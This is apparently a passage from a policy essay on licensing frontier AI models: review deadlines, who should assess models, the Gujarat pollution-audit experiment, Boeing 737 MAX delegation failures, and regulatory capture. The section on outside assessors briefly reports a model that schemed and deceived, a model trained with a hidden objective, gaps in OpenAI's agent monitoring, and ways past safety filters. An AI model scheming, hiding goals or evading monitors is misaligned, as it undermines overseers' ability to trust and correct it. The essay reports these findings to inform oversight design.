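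Unlimited extensions would avoid rushed approvals, but the queue would grow by six applications a year. After two years, 12 applications would be waiting, which is nearly five months of work, and every new applicant would wait behind them. By then many of the models in the queue would be obsolete.

Refusal by default is the safest rule for a model that might cause mass casualties, but it penalises developers when the regulator is short of staff. It would also let a government block one company's products, or the whole industry's, by leaving reviewers' posts empty. That is a realistic concern, given how quickly the American centre lost two directors.

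A sensible compromise would be to allow the regulator a single extension of perhaps three weeks, provided it stated in writing what it had not finished. If it still could not decide, the application would fail, and the regulator would publish a note saying that it had run out of time, not found a fault in the model. The developer would keep its place in the queue and get its fee back, and the previous approved version would stay on sale. A court could order the regulator to decide by a certain date, but not to approve the model.

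The regulator could also approve only the uses it had finished reviewing. If reviewers had completed everything except the biology tests, it might let Larkfield offer the model to 200 vetted software companies with biology questions blocked, provided the block had passed its own tests.

None of this would fix a permanent shortage of staff. The law could require the regulator to publish the number of reviews it fails to finish, and automatically raise the yearly charge on developers if it leaves more than two unfinished in a year. Developers would then pay for the extra reviewers they need without waiting for Congress to pass a new budget.

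## Who should do the reviewing, and who should pay them?

A charge on developers would pay for more reviewers but would not settle who employs them. They could be government staff, private firms that the government licenses, or the developer's own engineers acting on the regulator's behalf.

### Three arrangements

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would do the testing. Announcing the bill, Rep. Sara Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it also supports using licensed private assessors. A better reason to prefer government staff is that they don't depend on clients for business. They can also read secret intelligence about what terrorists and foreign states are attempting, and take a finding straight to an official with the power to act. However, they are poorly paid and answer to political superiors.

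According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act both rely on licensed private verifiers. Private firms can pay market salaries and take on extra people in busy months. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that the FRONTIER Act does not write one testing method into law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. The drawback is that the developer would normally choose its verifier. Anthropic's draft bill would also let developers pay their evaluators, provided this did not affect the evaluators' independence, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

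None of the three main bills would let a developer's employees act for the regulator, and the internal safety teams that companies promised in the September accord will answer to the companies. But the US aviation regulator has delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees for decades. Delegation is practical because the engineers who build a product know it best, are present when it changes, and cost the taxpayer little. A developer may alter an AI model every few days, too often for any outside body to examine every version. Many of the aircraft US airlines fly were certified with the help of manufacturers' employees, and no passenger on those airlines died in an accident from February 2009 to April 2018. Better pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to that record, so it shows only that delegation can coexist with a high level of safety.

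### When a company chooses its auditor

An auditor that depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to write a report the client will like. It can do this without lying, for example by stopping its tests a week early, accepting a doubtful explanation or calling a serious fault "moderate". In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting. Andersen would have put both fees at risk by objecting to Enron's accounts.

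Competition can make this worse, because a careful audit takes longer and costs more. In November a commercial auditor called for rules on the audits promised in the September accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that such rules would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The auditor has a business interest in such rules, but the best experiment on the question supports the argument.

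### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Audits often cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

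Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years, working with the state regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have an audit. They assigned 233 of these at random to the new system, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The other plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. The new system had four parts:

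- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the agency's.

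The agency also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of reports falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often only just. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement came from incentives rather than a better choice of auditors.

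Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them and would now learn how much they emitted.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right, but that evidence did not come from the random assignment. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

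### Would the Gujarat reform work for AI?

The old system's failure is at least as relevant to AI as the new system's success. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would require verifiers to hold a licence and follow conflict-of-interest rules, and they would lose the licence if their work proved inadequate. Gujarat's auditors already needed certification and could lose it when nearly a third of reports were false. The bill would also let the regulator order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, but it doesn't require random checks. ARI and its allies want audits to be mandatory and independent, but a law could make audits mandatory and still let the company choose its auditor.

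An AI verifier would depend on each client more than a pollution auditor does. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants, so a team with all 15 lost about 7% of its clients when one left. Only about five companies would have to hire a verifier under the July text, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. A verifier that worked for two of them would lose half its clients if it offended one.

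A regulator could adapt all four parts of the reform, but some would be much easier than others.

| Part of the reform | Version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The regulator draws a licensed assessor for each application | Few assessors qualify, and some will have worked for the applicant |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | A yearly charge on developers pays every assessor | Setting a fee that covers unusually difficult models |
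| Unannounced repeat tests | Government staff repeat a random fifth of reviews | Two competent teams may honestly disagree |
| Pay for accuracy | Assessors earn a bonus for finding faults the regulator has planted | Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones |

Central payment should come first, because it needs no new science and the cost is small for companies of this size. Random assignment is worth having even with only three eligible assessors, because the developer could no longer dismiss one for a bad report. The regulator would have to exclude any assessor with a financial interest in the applicant or its rivals.

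Repeat tests would be less effective for AI than they were in Gujarat. The technical agency there could measure the same chimney for the same pollutant, but no equally simple measurement shows whether a model could help to make a weapon. There would also be far fewer tests. If an assessor softened one review a year and the regulator repeated a fifth of all reviews, the regulator would take five years on average to repeat a softened one.

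A regulator could test assessors by planting faults in a model and checking whether they find them. Samuel Marks and colleagues tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and four teams that did not know the aim looked for it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The regulator would learn from such trials which assessors were skilled and how much access they needed.

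Licence revocation is a weaker threat in a small market. If only four verifiers existed, closing one would remove a quarter of the reviewing capacity, so officials might overlook poor work. The July text would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had engaged in wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might take the job, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity would remove one of the penalties for carelessness, which is another reason to require repeat tests.

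Factories in Gujarat changed their behaviour in response to honest reports because the regulator could fine or close them. Under the September accord, no official would have the power to act on an auditor's report about an AI company, however honest it was.

### What outside assessors have achieved so far

AI developers have given some outsiders deep access since 2025, and those outsiders have found faults that the developers missed. In 2025 the US testing centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past Anthropic's filters, so the company redesigned them.

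Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and mostly accepted their conclusions, but found weak reasoning behind them. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

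These assessors have a good record, given that they had no legal right of access. Their clearest successes involved specific faults that the developer wanted to repair. The record is much weaker evidence of what would happen if an assessor's finding threatened a launch worth billions of dollars, because in all these cases the developer decided what to do next. Developers also choose whom to invite, so the companies with the most to hide may be missing from the record.

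Developers can influence an assessor even when they don't pay it. METR is funded mainly by donations, but it disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A licensing law should let a developer request redactions but leave the decision to the regulator. The July FRONTIER text would partly achieve this by having verifiers send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time.

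### How delegation failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

Boeing employees had approved much of the design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The FAA decides which parts of a certification to handle itself and which to delegate. For the delegated parts, authorised employees of the manufacturer check that the design meets the rules and sign off on the government's behalf. The manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

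During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and made the system work at low speeds as well as high ones. The US transport department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

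The House transport committee's final report, published in September 2020, gave evidence of that pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

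The FAA's own staff also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging, including one about protecting the plane's rudder cables. Replacing Boeing's representatives with civil servants would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

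In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA now has to approve the people who act for it, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Before delegating approval of a critical new design feature, the FAA has to check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react to that feature.

An AI regulator could likewise let a developer's employees confirm that a minor update had passed an agreed set of tests. It should not let them judge a new ability or decide whether a change is minor, because a change that key reviewers did not hear about made MCAS dangerous. These employees would also need direct contact with the regulator and protection against dismissal.

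### Capture, careers and political pressure

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A company gains a great deal from a favourable decision and will spend heavily to get it, while each member of the public has only a small stake. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who work with a company's engineers every day and depend on them for information may gradually adopt their view of what is reasonable.

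People also move between regulators and companies, which critics call the revolving door. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in a 2018 study that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. The same could happen with safety-case reviewers, who would also make technical judgments about applications from possible future employers. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and three colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement. A lawyer can impress future employers by winning cases. An AI regulator could create a similar incentive by crediting reviewers by name when they find serious faults.

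A cooling-off period stops officials from joining a company they have recently reviewed. A ban of one or two years would make reviewers less tempted to please a company that might hire them, but it would discourage specialists from joining the regulator. To make the job more attractive, the regulator could pay former reviewers during the ban. If 25 reviewers left each year and each received a year's salary of $195,000, this would cost about $5 million a year. New recruits would also need to sell their shares in AI companies and stay out of decisions about former employers.

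Politicians can press a regulator to approve a favoured company's model or to block a critic's. The usual protection is a fixed term for the regulator's head, but this does not reliably protect them in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the consumer finance regulator's single director at will. Commissions with several members have traditionally had more protection, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, years before his term ended.

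Courts can provide another check. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release, and TechSpot reports that no other department could suspend a model. This would make it harder to punish a company for political reasons, though it could also help a developer delay a justified order. In urgent cases, the judge could instead review the order after it took effect.

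Published reasons make interference easier to see. The regulator should publish the reviewers' recommendation with the final decision, leaving out only dangerous details and genuine secrets. A manager who overruled the reviewers would have to sign an explanation. FAA managers might have hesitated to overrule their engineers on the rudder cables if they had expected the public to read the engineers' objections.

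A second reviewer, from a different team or another country's institute, could write a separate recommendation before seeing the first, so that one compromised official could not decide an application alone. This safeguard would be weaker if both reviewers hoped to work for the same few companies, so at least one should come from a body whose staff rarely move to developers.

The regulator should rotate the inspectors it stations at a developer, because they may come to think of the developer's staff as colleagues. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited its resident inspectors to about seven years at one plant, which would be far too long in AI. With four inspectors at each developer, the regulator could replace one every six months. Each would then stay for two years, and three experienced inspectors would always be there to train the newcomer. Rotation does little, however, if the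 company still pays its inspectors. Gujarat's auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but the next plant also chose and paid its own auditor.
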